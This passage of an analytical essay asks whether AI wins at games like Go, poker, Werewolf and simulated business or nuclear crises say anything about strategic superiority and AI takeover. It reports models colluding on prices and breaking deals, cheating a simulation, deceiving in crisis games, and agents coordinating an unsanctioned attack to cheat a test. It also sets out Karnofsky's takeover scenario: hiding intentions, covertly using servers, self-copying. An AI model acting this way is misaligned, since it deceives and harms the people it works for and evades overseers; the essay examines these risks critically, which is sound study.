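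Finding an exploit can take a lot of computation, but only one member of a group has to do it. Wang and colleagues needed years of processor time to find the ring attack, while Pelrine could learn it by studying games. Since every copy of KataGo has the same weakness, sharing the method makes the group's boards dependent in the way described earlier. An opponent who knows the method can win without being strong enough to beat KataGo in an ordinary game.

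The program's developers can share a repair just as easily. In the nine rounds of training, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing to find attacks as to defend against them. Developers who saw an exploit in one game could therefore protect every copy against that attack, much as Libratus filled gaps in its strategy overnight. But a repair takes time, and the repaired program may still lose to a variation of the attack. In a simultaneous exhibition, every copy could lose before anyone repaired the program.

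## Experiments on whether game skill carries over

Most of the programs described so far play a single game. AlphaGo can't play chess, and Pluribus can't play bridge. Their victories are evidence of wider ability only if what they learned, or how they learned it, also works outside those games.

People use the word "transfer" for three different things: using a trained player on another task, such as trying to use Pluribus's poker strategy to negotiate a salary; reusing a training method on another game, starting from scratch; and training a general-purpose model on games and finding that it improves at mathematics. Reusing a method is not transfer in the strict sense, because nothing learned in one game improves play in the other.

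### One method, three separate players

AlphaZero is the usual example of a general game-playing program. DeepMind used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate neural network for each game, starting from random play. Training took about nine hours for chess, twelve for shogi and thirteen days for Go. Although chess and shogi are closely related, the shogi network did not benefit from what the chess network had learned, and the finished chess network could not play shogi or Go.

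AlphaZero therefore shows that one training method can work for several games, but it doesn't show that skill in one game carries over to another. The method also doesn't work equally well for every game, since self-play from scratch produced only a mediocre player in seven-player Diplomacy.

A language model uses the same network to play chess, write code and answer questions, so training it on one task can make it better or worse at the others.

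### Teaching a language model with noughts and crosses

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this, using a training method called *SPIRAL* on five language models with four to eight billion parameters. Each model played three simple two-player games against itself: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker, and a negotiation over resources. It wrote out its reasoning before each move, and the only reward was the result of the game. The training contained no mathematics problems.

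The same network played both sides, which is a problem when one side has an advantage. If the first player wins 60 per cent of games and loses the rest, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the first player averages 0.2 and the second −0.2. SPIRAL keeps a running average for each side of each game and subtracts it from the result, so a win counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and just named a move.

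Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and other academic subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 records of a larger model playing the three games. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before training | After imitating game records | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
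| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Every model improved, and self-play always did better on average than imitation. A model trained against a fixed opponent, one of Google's small Gemini models, went from winning no games to winning 62.5 per cent of them, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not help.

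To find out what had carried over, Liu and colleagues used another language model to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. These figures are consistent with transfer but do not establish it, because the models had seen plenty of case-by-case mathematics before they played any games.

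The gains depend heavily on the starting model. The three models that gained 8 to 10.5 points were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. The other two had already had such training and gained 2.0 and 1.4 points.

Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base also played badly. Against a Gemini model it won 17.5 per cent of games at noughts and crosses, fewer than the 24.5 per cent won by a player choosing moves at random. After training, it won an average of 59.5 per cent across six games, but the ordinary version of the model, which its developers had tuned to follow instructions, already won 57.6 per cent. Some of what SPIRAL taught the base model was therefore probably how to work through a question and give a usable answer, which other kinds of training also teach.

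Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the same model's average on the questions from 34.0 to 43.4, about nine-tenths of the gain from all three games. A poker game with so few decisions can't contain much strategy that would help in a mathematics exam. The game more likely gave the model practice in a way of reasoning it could already use.

### Later tests of the same idea

*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for SPIRAL. This independent team ran the published code on Qwen3-4B-Base and compared it with their own method. The model scored 50 per cent on problems from the AMC-23 mathematics competition before SPIRAL training and 45 per cent afterwards, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6. The set has only 40 problems, so the decline amounts to two problems and could easily be chance. SPIRAL gained 18 points on another mathematics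 set in the new run. The new run was not an exact repetition, because Feng, Yin and colleagues used their own training settings.

Feng and colleagues' own method adjusts the reward according to how the model reasons. GPT-4 grades each game record, and a win reached through a rule such as "King beats Queen" counts for less than one reached by comparing expected values. This raised the score on a harder competition, AIME 2024, from 10 to 20 per cent, or three more problems out of 30. Because GPT-4's grades affected the reward, the model was no longer learning from game results alone.

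In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative comparison. They had language models write 26 new two-player games and checked each game by having a second model program it independently from the same description. They then added the three games from SPIRAL. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, played all 29 games against itself, and one group of smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning. A second group of the same smaller models imitated its reasoning on SPIRAL's games alone, and a third on ordinary problems in logic, mathematics and tracking objects. All three groups received the same amount of text. Finally, the models trained on all 29 games played against themselves.

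The table shows average scores on 13 tests.

| Model | Before | Ordinary problems | SPIRAL's 3 games | All 29 games | All 29 games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Copying a stronger model's reasoning produced 84 to 97 per cent of each model's total gain, and self-play then added 0.3 to 2.8 points. For three of the models, training on ordinary problems worked about as well as training on SPIRAL's games. For Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems worked far better, and SPIRAL's games did not help at all.

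The larger collection did, however, lead to better mathematics scores on Qwen3-4B-Base than the ordinary problems did, 45.7 against 40.6 per cent, although 43 per cent of the ordinary problems were competition mathematics and the games included none. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new games require arithmetic to score a hand or value a set of goods. Increasing the variety from 4 kinds of game to 23, with the number of game records held constant, also raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5.

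Other studies also find that transfer depends on the model and the task:

- *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) taught a model from records of a program searching through game moves, and reports that its mathematics average rose from 24.1 to 36.6.
- In *ChessArena* (2025), a model trained on chess improved on one mathematics test and one set of logic puzzles but stayed about level elsewhere.
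- *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) found that exploration games helped most with other games, and that for some games, training on a different game worked better than training on the game itself.
- *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on identical mathematics data, and on many other tasks one got better where the other got worse.

### Better answers or better formatting?

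A model can also score higher without giving better answers. Testers usually use a program to extract the answer from the model's text, and some of these programs look only inside a marked box. If training teaches a model to put its answer in the box, the program will count correct answers that it previously missed.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect on models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. On 500 school science questions, one such model appeared to improve by 30.6 percentage points. When Lyu used a program that also read answers outside the box, the improvement was only 9.8 points. Across four pairs of models from before and after training, 82 per cent of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from where the model wrote its answer.

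Those models had trained on mathematics, but the warning also applies to game training. Li and colleagues' models had to put each move in a box, and two of the eight tests in the SPIRAL experiment are multiple-choice.

However, formatting probably doesn't explain everything. Lyu found almost no formatting effect on ordinary mathematics questions, where models already boxed their answers before training, and SPIRAL's largest gains were in mathematics. Lyu also found almost no effect in a larger model trained by another method. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), which studied a different reasoning task, found that rewarding a model only for using the right format left its average on other tests unchanged at 49.4 per cent. Scoring the game-trained models' saved answers with a second program would take little effort and largely settle the matter, but no published study seems to have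 done this.

Some of the skill learned in a game may be too narrow to transfer. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three very small language models to choose the best move at noughts and crosses. Before training, the models chose it at most 8 per cent of the time, even when forced to answer in the right format. Afterwards they chose it 27 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the model and how the board was presented.

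The best model scored 73 per cent on boards described in words but only 44 per cent on boards drawn with text characters. When Nagar and Tan rotated or reflected a position, the models chose the corresponding move little more than half the time. A person who understood the game would recognise these as the same position. Training had strengthened the best model's internal signals for how far the game had progressed much more than its signals for a threat that a player must block. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may well learn the game in a more general way.

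Some evidence exists about stronger models from 2026, but it concerns what they learn while playing, without retraining. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had models play an unfamiliar game ten times, either unchanged or with new details but the same underlying rules. Changing the details slowed Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 less than it slowed several other models. In one management game, Opus 5 used a rule about what earlier bosses wanted when it met new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss from scratch.

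These training studies provide little evidence about facing many opponents. SPIRAL and the experiments that built on it used only two-player zero-sum games, in which coalitions cannot form. *MARSHAL* (2025), which also includes cooperative games, reports that its training helped models work together in teams of AI agents. But it also trained on two-player games and leaves larger groups of players for future work because the opponents' changing behaviour makes learning harder.

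### Does chess make people better at mathematics?

In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, who had earlier studied Kasparov's exhibitions, combined the results of many experiments and found that pupils who learned chess did better at mathematics. However, few of the experiments had compared chess with another new activity, so the improvement may have come from the extra attention or excitement. In 2017, they reported an experiment with 233 primary school pupils, some of whom had 25 hours of chess lessons while others played draughts or had no extra activity. The three groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving. A smaller experiment with Go in place of draughts also found no significant difference. The draughts players were a comparison group, like the models that Li and colleagues trained on ordinary problems, and in both cases a fair comparison removed much of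 the apparent benefit of games.

### Poker and Werewolf between language models

General-purpose models can also play games with several sides without special training. Most public results come from contests in which models play only each other, so they show which model is best but not how well any of them would do against experts.

Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and the data science company Kaggle, added poker and the party game Werewolf in February 2026. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who know each other's identities, and the other players, the villagers, have to find them by talking. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) describes Werewolf as the platform's first team game. The werewolves start as a coalition, and their shared secret gives them an advantage over the much larger group of villagers.

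According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every Game Arena ranking around the time of the launch, but they played only against other models. In Werewolf, a villager's success also depends on the other villagers, so a model could do well among models it can easily read and badly among people. Like a chess engine's rating, a model's Werewolf rating is meaningful only within the group that played.

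The poker ranking may not have been final, because Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced a tournament alongside the new games. The tournament appears to have used two-player poker. If so, its results don't measure skill at a full table.

Nine models competed in an earlier poker contest that ran for a week in autumn 2025. SweetSoftPillow reports in *AI Poker Tournament Results* that each started with $100,000 and played 3,799 hands. OpenAI's o3 finished first with a profit of $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made $33,641, and Meta's Llama 4 lost all its money. The gap between first and second was about 80 cents per hand, and a few large pots could have reversed their order. Pluribus's results were hard to interpret even after 10,000 hands and a correction for luck, so this contest could distinguish the best models from the worst but could not reliably rank the best ones.

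The software company dev.fun ran an open tournament called Poker Arena, in which programmers entered AI agents at six-player tables for a share of $50,000. According to dev.fun's *Hobbyist coders take on PhD labs with AI Agents* (2026), more than 30,000 agents registered, and they played 1.2 million hands in the first week. The best agents were to play the professional Tom Dwan at the end of June 2026, with another well-known professional, Daniel Cates, also taking part. No result of that final seems to have been published, so it provides no evidence either way.

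Even a clear win would have been hard to interpret. If luck played as large a part as in the 2019 experiment, a player with Pluribus's estimated advantage would be ahead after 500 hands only about 55 per cent of the time. Entrants could also let their agents use solvers, programs that calculate near-equilibrium poker strategies. A language model that looked up its moves in a solver could beat Dwan without being good at poker itself. The tournament had a separate research section where everyone used the same language model, which would be a better test of the other parts of each agent.

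### Three rival vending machines

Running a business is closer to strategy outside games, because competitors can make deals and customers and suppliers also matter. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, created Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the model's tasks as managing stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines.

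In a vending simulation published in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street in San Francisco. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to the TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed.

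If the three machines sold equal numbers of bottles at $2.15, each would earn 65 cents on a third of all sales. If Sol cut its price by a cent and every customer bought from the cheapest machine, Sol would earn 64 cents on every sale, almost three times as much in total. As in the heads-or-tails game, the agreement is unstable because any member can gain by leaving it, and the others can respond by cutting their prices too.

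Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, so Sol's betrayal did not make it the most successful business. The opponents were all models, so we can't tell from this result whether an experienced shopkeeper would have earned more or trusted Sol's offer.

The designers of a simulation also decide which strategies succeed, because they choose how customers react to a one-cent price difference, whether a broken promise has lasting consequences and whether anyone enforces the law. Real competitors who fix prices risk prosecution, and a partner who has been cheated may sue or warn other businesses. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the Arena knew they were in a simulation, that nobody outside it effectively enforced any rules, and that the models behaved worse there than when they ran a machine alone. A high balance may therefore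 show that a model is good at exploiting the simulation, much as the attacker in the previous section could beat KataGo despite being bad at Go.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models lead rival nuclear powers in crisis games with no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

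Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could announce restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides chose at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that model was told it was an accident.

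The models often tried to deceive each other. Threats led to a stronger response more often than they made the other side back down. No model withdrew or made a concession, though some reduced the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks happened, but rarely.

The results depended strongly on whether the crisis had a deadline:

| Model | Record against the other two models | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
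|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 wins, 4 losses | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 wins, 6 losses | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 wins, 8 losses | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one, so a different mix of scenarios could have put GPT-5.2 first. The overall ranking is also weak evidence because a player would finish 8–4 or better against an equally good opponent about 19 per cent of the time.

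Every simulated game had a winner, usually by knockout, and the win rate counts a victory after a nuclear exchange the same as any other. A real government would regard many such victories as disasters. A real crisis is not zero-sum, since both sides are better off if they avoid a war. A model that maximises its win rate may therefore be a poor strategist by the standards of the people involved.

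The simulation is still useful for showing how models reason and what they do under pressure. Payne also argues that researchers need to calibrate such simulations against known patterns of human behaviour before relying on them. He cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Each of Payne's games had only two states, so a model never had to keep allies or prevent other countries from uniting against it.

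### Winning against a field

In some contests, an AI can beat many opponents who have almost no way to affect its performance. For example, at the 2025 world final of the ICPC, a programming competition for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. The human teams each had three members, who were among the best student programmers in the world. The system had the same problems and time limit but was not included in the official ranking.

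A large field makes such a contest harder to win because an AI has to beat the best performance that anyone produces on the day. If each of 100 teams had an independent 1 per cent chance of solving every problem, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them did. But the teams can't make the problems harder for the AI or interfere with its programs, so even if they all decided to work against it, they could only try to solve more problems themselves.

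Pooling answers would not have helped the human teams in 2025 either, because there was one problem that none of them solved. They might have solved it by working on it together from the start, but the competition was not designed to test a large team whose members consult each other.

The Metaculus Cup, which an AI won in 2026, is a similar contest in forecasting. Entrants estimate the probability of events such as election results, and score well if they give high probabilities to what happens. The questions concern the real world, where the rules are not fixed and much of the relevant information is missing, so forecasting well is closer to strategic judgement than playing chess well is. Anyone can enter, and the field includes both amateurs and very experienced forecasters.

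Forecasting still leaves out the part of strategy that depends on opponents' reactions. An AI that gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning an election does not cause the other parties to change their campaigns. If the AI ran that candidate's campaign, the other parties would respond to its actions and might agree to support a single rival.

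## Arguments from game victories to real conflicts

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that AlphaZero could beat all of humanity combined at chess. The post imagines the world's grandmasters working together and playing one move a day. Its author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the grandmasters won one. If draws don't count, AlphaZero would need to win about 99.3 per cent of the remaining games to have an even chance of winning the bet. Nobody has staged the match, but the bet looks reasonable if the grandmasters can't use a chess engine.

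A result like this says nothing directly about who would win a war or a political struggle. To get from one to the other, an argument needs four premises:

1. The AI can beat many experts in a game.
2. The skill that wins the game also works outside it.
3. Real conflicts reward that skill as much as the game does.
4. The other side can't make up for its lower skill with greater numbers or resources, or by uniting.

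The evidence that an AI can beat many experts is very strong for chess and weak for games in which all the opponents unite from the start. There is less evidence that skill at games carries over to other tasks. Training on games made some small language models better at mathematics, but the studies that found this didn't test strategy in real conflicts.

*Generalisation isn't actually that important* argues that an AI could defeat humanity without being better than people at every task, and gives the example of Stockfish, which beats every human despite its blind spots. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an AI with a few childish weaknesses must be harmless. It is less convincing when opponents can look for those weaknesses, as they did with KataGo.

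### What games supply and the world may not

Games also have features that help a program and that a real conflict may lack. Some of the contests in earlier sections lacked one of them:

| Feature | How it helps a program | Contests that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Practice resembles the real contest | The Metaculus Cup, which asks about real events |
| Equal starts | Skill doesn't have to make up for a deficit | Leela's handicap games |
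| A clear score | The program can learn from results | Simulated nuclear crises, in which a "win" could be a disaster |
| Unlimited practice | The program can learn from millions of mistakes | Diplomacy with people, which Cicero learned partly from a limited set of human games |
| Opponents without tools | People have only their own skill | Pelrine's games against KataGo, using an attack that a computer had found |
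| A ban on collusion | Opponents can't combine their strength | Diplomacy, and the vending machine simulation |

Pluribus's match against five professionals seems to have had all six features, and every contest had at least half of them. When one was removed, the AI often lost much of its advantage, as KataGo and Leela did, but an AI still won the Metaculus Cup.

Practice may be the hardest of these features to replace. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, point out that a program learning chess can try a move, see what happens, then return to the same position and try another. Nobody can return to an earlier point in a war and try again. They add that a program may learn exponentially less from each attempt as the task gets longer. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, the program will finish a 100-step task 37 per cent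 of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts.

Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding progress along the way or by building a simulation. Since 2022, they have also used this kind of training successfully outside games, such as on mathematics problems. But a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem within seconds, while the results of a political strategy may take years to appear.

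### Would a richer world reward skill more?

The forum post on AlphaZero argues that even extreme skill at chess didn't produce anything like magic. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years, and experts can understand most of its moves. The post predicts the same for a superintelligent AI asked to invent a fusion power plant. The AI would run imperfect simulations and learn from experiments, as human engineers do, but more efficiently.

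Readers of the post replied that chess may have little left to discover. In Go, the best programs play openings that professionals used to consider bad, such as invading a corner very early, and people have since copied these moves. At noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can't beat a careful human. If machines gain a larger advantage in richer games, they might gain a still larger one in the real world. One reader added that the world contains "hacks" that chess lacks, since living things run on molecular machinery far more advanced than anything people can build.

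Three games are too few to establish such a trend, and factors other than richness matter too. Poker and Generals.io also have an enormous number of possible situations, but luck and hidden information let weaker players win quite often.

The post also estimated that removing AlphaZero's queen would lower its rating from about 3500 to 1500, so that a grandmaster rated 2500 would reliably crush it. Leela has since drawn a very fast match against Nakamura while playing without its queen. The post was right that skill has limits, but those limits were further away than it estimated, at least in fast games.

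### Winning by numbers instead of skill

In these arguments, the AI has more skill and its opponents have greater numbers. Holden Karnofsky reversed this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AIs with only human-level skill could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He set aside whether AIs would want to do this and asked what would happen if they coordinated to try.

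His estimate of their number starts from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI might need. He assumes that developers create a system around 2036 that can do anything a person can do from a computer. Training it takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run copies for a total of

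10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would be over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies wouldn't need to sleep, so if they worked around the clock at human speed, they would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time workers.

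The figure is very sensitive to its inputs. If each copy took a hundred times as much computing to run, there would be only 3 million. Karnofsky, however, treats the number as a starting point, because the AIs could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines. He also says his source's central assumptions would have given a higher figure than the one he used.

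Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop the AIs by switching off the servers, because the AIs would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, much as revolutionaries avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. Meanwhile they would try to obtain a "headquarters", meaning property and servers that nobody could easily shut down. They might persuade or threaten people into renting these for them, secretly use a company's servers while appearing to work for it, or make a deal with a government. From this headquarters, they could recruit more allies and develop weapons.

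He thinks creating only a few AIs would not necessarily be safer. If most of the world's computers were not running AIs, a single escaped AI could rent or break into them and copy itself, with little competition from other AIs.

He also argues that having AI spread across many companies and governments would not maintain a balance of power if the AIs worked with each other instead of with their owners. He expects some warning signs, but notes that civil wars have those too, and that people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together.

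Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on any game victory. Extra copies of an AI are no use in a single game of chess, but an economy or a war has millions of separate jobs for them to do. His argument does require the copies to coordinate against people, which he assumes from the start.

### Could anyone put 300 million copies to work?

The number of AI copies may matter less than it seems, because somebody has to divide up the work and resolve disputes between teams. If a trading company suddenly got a million new employees, its managers would not know what to do with most of them. Putting the results to use also takes physical work and time. A drug that the copies discovered in January would still need clinical trials, a factory and a regulator's approval, so it would probably not be on sale by December.

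Karnofsky's short scenario mostly leaves out how other countries would react. A government that feared a rival's monopoly on human-level AI might try to steal or sabotage the technology, perhaps before the first system was ready. Much of the research could then come under military control and go into weapons and surveillance.

These objections make Karnofsky's scenario less predictable but not much safer. A country in second place would have a strong reason to skip safety work. Governments might also build secret research sites with their own power supply and protection against missiles, and such a site would serve AIs well as a headquarters. Karnofsky thinks a fairly modest amount of secure property could be enough, so his conclusion could hold even if most of the 300 million copies had nothing useful to do.

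### People will have AI too

A grandmaster who plays Stockfish is not allowed an engine, but people in a real conflict will use every tool they have. Barak and Edelman therefore argue against comparing an AI with unaided humans. They propose comparing a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

They distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. Designing a bridge is short-term in their sense, because engineers can check the design before anyone builds it. A ten-year company strategy is long-term, because nobody can be confident it will work until they try it. They argue that an AI with long-term goals of its own could take over only if AIs without such goals were far less useful in several important fields. Otherwise people could keep up by using the safer kind.

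People would not need to be as clever as their advisers for this to work, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Students learn quantum mechanics in a few years, although it took humanity thousands of years to discover. An AI adviser could explain that selling a product at a loss will increase the company's market share, and its employer could see whether it did. An AI chief executive might instead follow a plan that made sense only as a whole, like a queen sacrifice that leads to a win many moves later, and its employers would have to trust it blindly.

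Chess is a slightly worrying precedent. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. A player with an engine can still match another engine, but only by playing the moves their own engine recommends. If strategy developed the same way, people would be safe only as long as their AI advisers acted in their interests.

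In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs that people turn to for help might join the other AIs. Barak and Edelman reply that a system designed to have only short-term goals can't aim to take over the world. They concede in a footnote that training could produce long-term goals by accident, but they think preventing this would be easier than giving the right goals to an AI designed to have long-term ones.

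Such an accident is easy to imagine. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it when users report no problems in the first hour. The AI might learn to block the reports. If the company found out a month later and trained it to stop, the AI could learn either to be honest or to hide the problems for longer than a month. The company would see the same improvement either way. But an AI would have to be extremely good at hiding problems to never get caught, and dishonest software costs a business money, so companies would have good reason to look for the cause.

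### Agents that coordinated on their own

The research nonprofit METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents delegated work to each other and that some accepted failure on their own tasks to help the group.

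This makes Karnofsky's assumption about coordination more plausible than it was in 2022, because large numbers of AI agents can organise themselves without anyone telling them to. It also partly resolves the doubt about managing so many copies, although 1,200 is far fewer than 300 million. About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, so even similar systems don't automatically act together.

However, the incident is poor evidence that AI is strategically superior to people. The agents were trying to cheat on a test. They did not have to sustain a plan for years against opposition from governments, or keep anything they gained. When an attack succeeds because security is weak, its success may be stronger evidence of the weak security than of the attacker's ability. A commentary from the University of Sydney, written before METR published its findings, called the incident a failure of security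 governance and rejected the idea that it revealed an emerging superintelligence.

Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky had used, was one of the report's three authors and took a much more pessimistic view. Mother Jones quotes her as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage is her impression rather than a measurement. She and the Sydney commentary could both be right, since bad security may have made the attack possible and the scale of the coordination could still be a serious warning.

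The investigation also illustrated the problem with relying on AI helpers. The three investigators had too much data to read themselves, so they depended heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

### Long plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman's other main argument is that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model is far better than a simple rule at predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a day next year it can do little better than the seasonal average. They expect business and politics to be similar, because in both, many unpredictable people keep reacting to each other.

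The benefit of more accurate measurements can diminish quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, making the initial measurements 1,000 times more accurate extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because about ten doublings cancel the improvement.

Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees and 0.6 for mayors. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They conclude that fast information processing, which they see as AI's main potential advantage, is not the key to leadership.

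This is the weakest part of the argument. An army test measures only some kinds of ability, and companies also choose their leaders for experience and connections. The leaders' high pay could even mean that slightly better judgement is worth a lot. In the same data, chief executives of large companies scored higher than those of small ones. Differences between humans are also weak evidence about a system that might be far outside the human range.

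A reader of their essay objected that an AI would need only one brilliant long-term plan to succeed. That is true, but the AI would have to recognise the plan in advance, which unpredictability makes difficult.

A better reply, from a comment quoted on the AI website Understanding AI, is that fast reactions can make up for poor predictions. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but control systems that are not very intelligent can contain it because they correct it so quickly. An AI might likewise do well in politics or war by adjusting its plan every minute instead of foreseeing the next ten years. But the reactor has powerful magnets built to contain the gas. An AI trying to steer a country would have much less control over it and, unlike the reactor's control systems, would face people deliberately working against it.

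### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use chess to argue that people can predict what a superintelligent AI would achieve without being able to predict its individual actions. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they could not predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish in a game against them, because they would have to play as well as Stockfish to do so. They could still easily predict that it would win. They argue that a smarter AI would likewise be harder to predict step by step but more certain to reach its goal.

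They explain in a footnote why this is not a contradiction. The rules of chess determine what follows from every move, but nobody can work out all the consequences. When a much stronger player makes a surprising move, a weaker player should assume there is a good reason for it.

The chess analogy is an effective answer to people who won't take the danger seriously until someone describes exactly how an AI would win, because a beginner can't describe how Stockfish will beat him either. But we can be confident in Stockfish because it has played an enormous number of games under the same rules. Under different conditions, that confidence may be misplaced. Anyone who bet on KataGo against Pelrine because of KataGo's reputation would have lost. No AI has a comparable record in open-ended conflicts, so the analogy explains what would follow if an AI were as far ahead in them as Stockfish is in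 chess, but doesn't show that any AI is or will be that far ahead.

Predicting the winner is easy only when skill matters much more than luck. A top professional will almost certainly beat a beginner over 100,000 hands of poker, but could easily lose any one of them. An attempted takeover might be more like a single hand, but an AI that could hide its intentions could wait until its chances were very good.

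The analogy works best for two sides. With more players, even perfect play may not prevent a loss. For example, two partners with a shared coin can beat a third player at heads or tails. Several powerful AIs with conflicting goals could not all get what they wanted, however clever they were.

### How many tasks are like chess?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI can get as far ahead of humans in most real tasks as it has in chess. In September 2025 they argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that huge amounts of calculation give a computer a decisive advantage in chess, but that a trained team with fairly simple tools can already forecast almost as well as the available information allows. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which changed the world gradually.

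For example, suppose that a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election, given all the available information. Forecasters often measure their error by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Someone who says 70 per cent has an average error of 0.21, and no forecaster can do better with the same information. Someone who says 60 per cent has an average error of 0.22. A superhuman forecaster can therefore improve only slightly on a good human one. A small advantage can still be valuable to someone who makes thousands of bets, though, and a forecaster who finds new information can lower this minimum error.

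They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI's victory in the 2026 Metaculus Cup is evidence against the forecasting prediction but doesn't refute it, because the tournament did not test the AI against trained teams with such tools. Cicero's poor record at persuasion doesn't support the persuasion prediction today, because the program dates from 2022.

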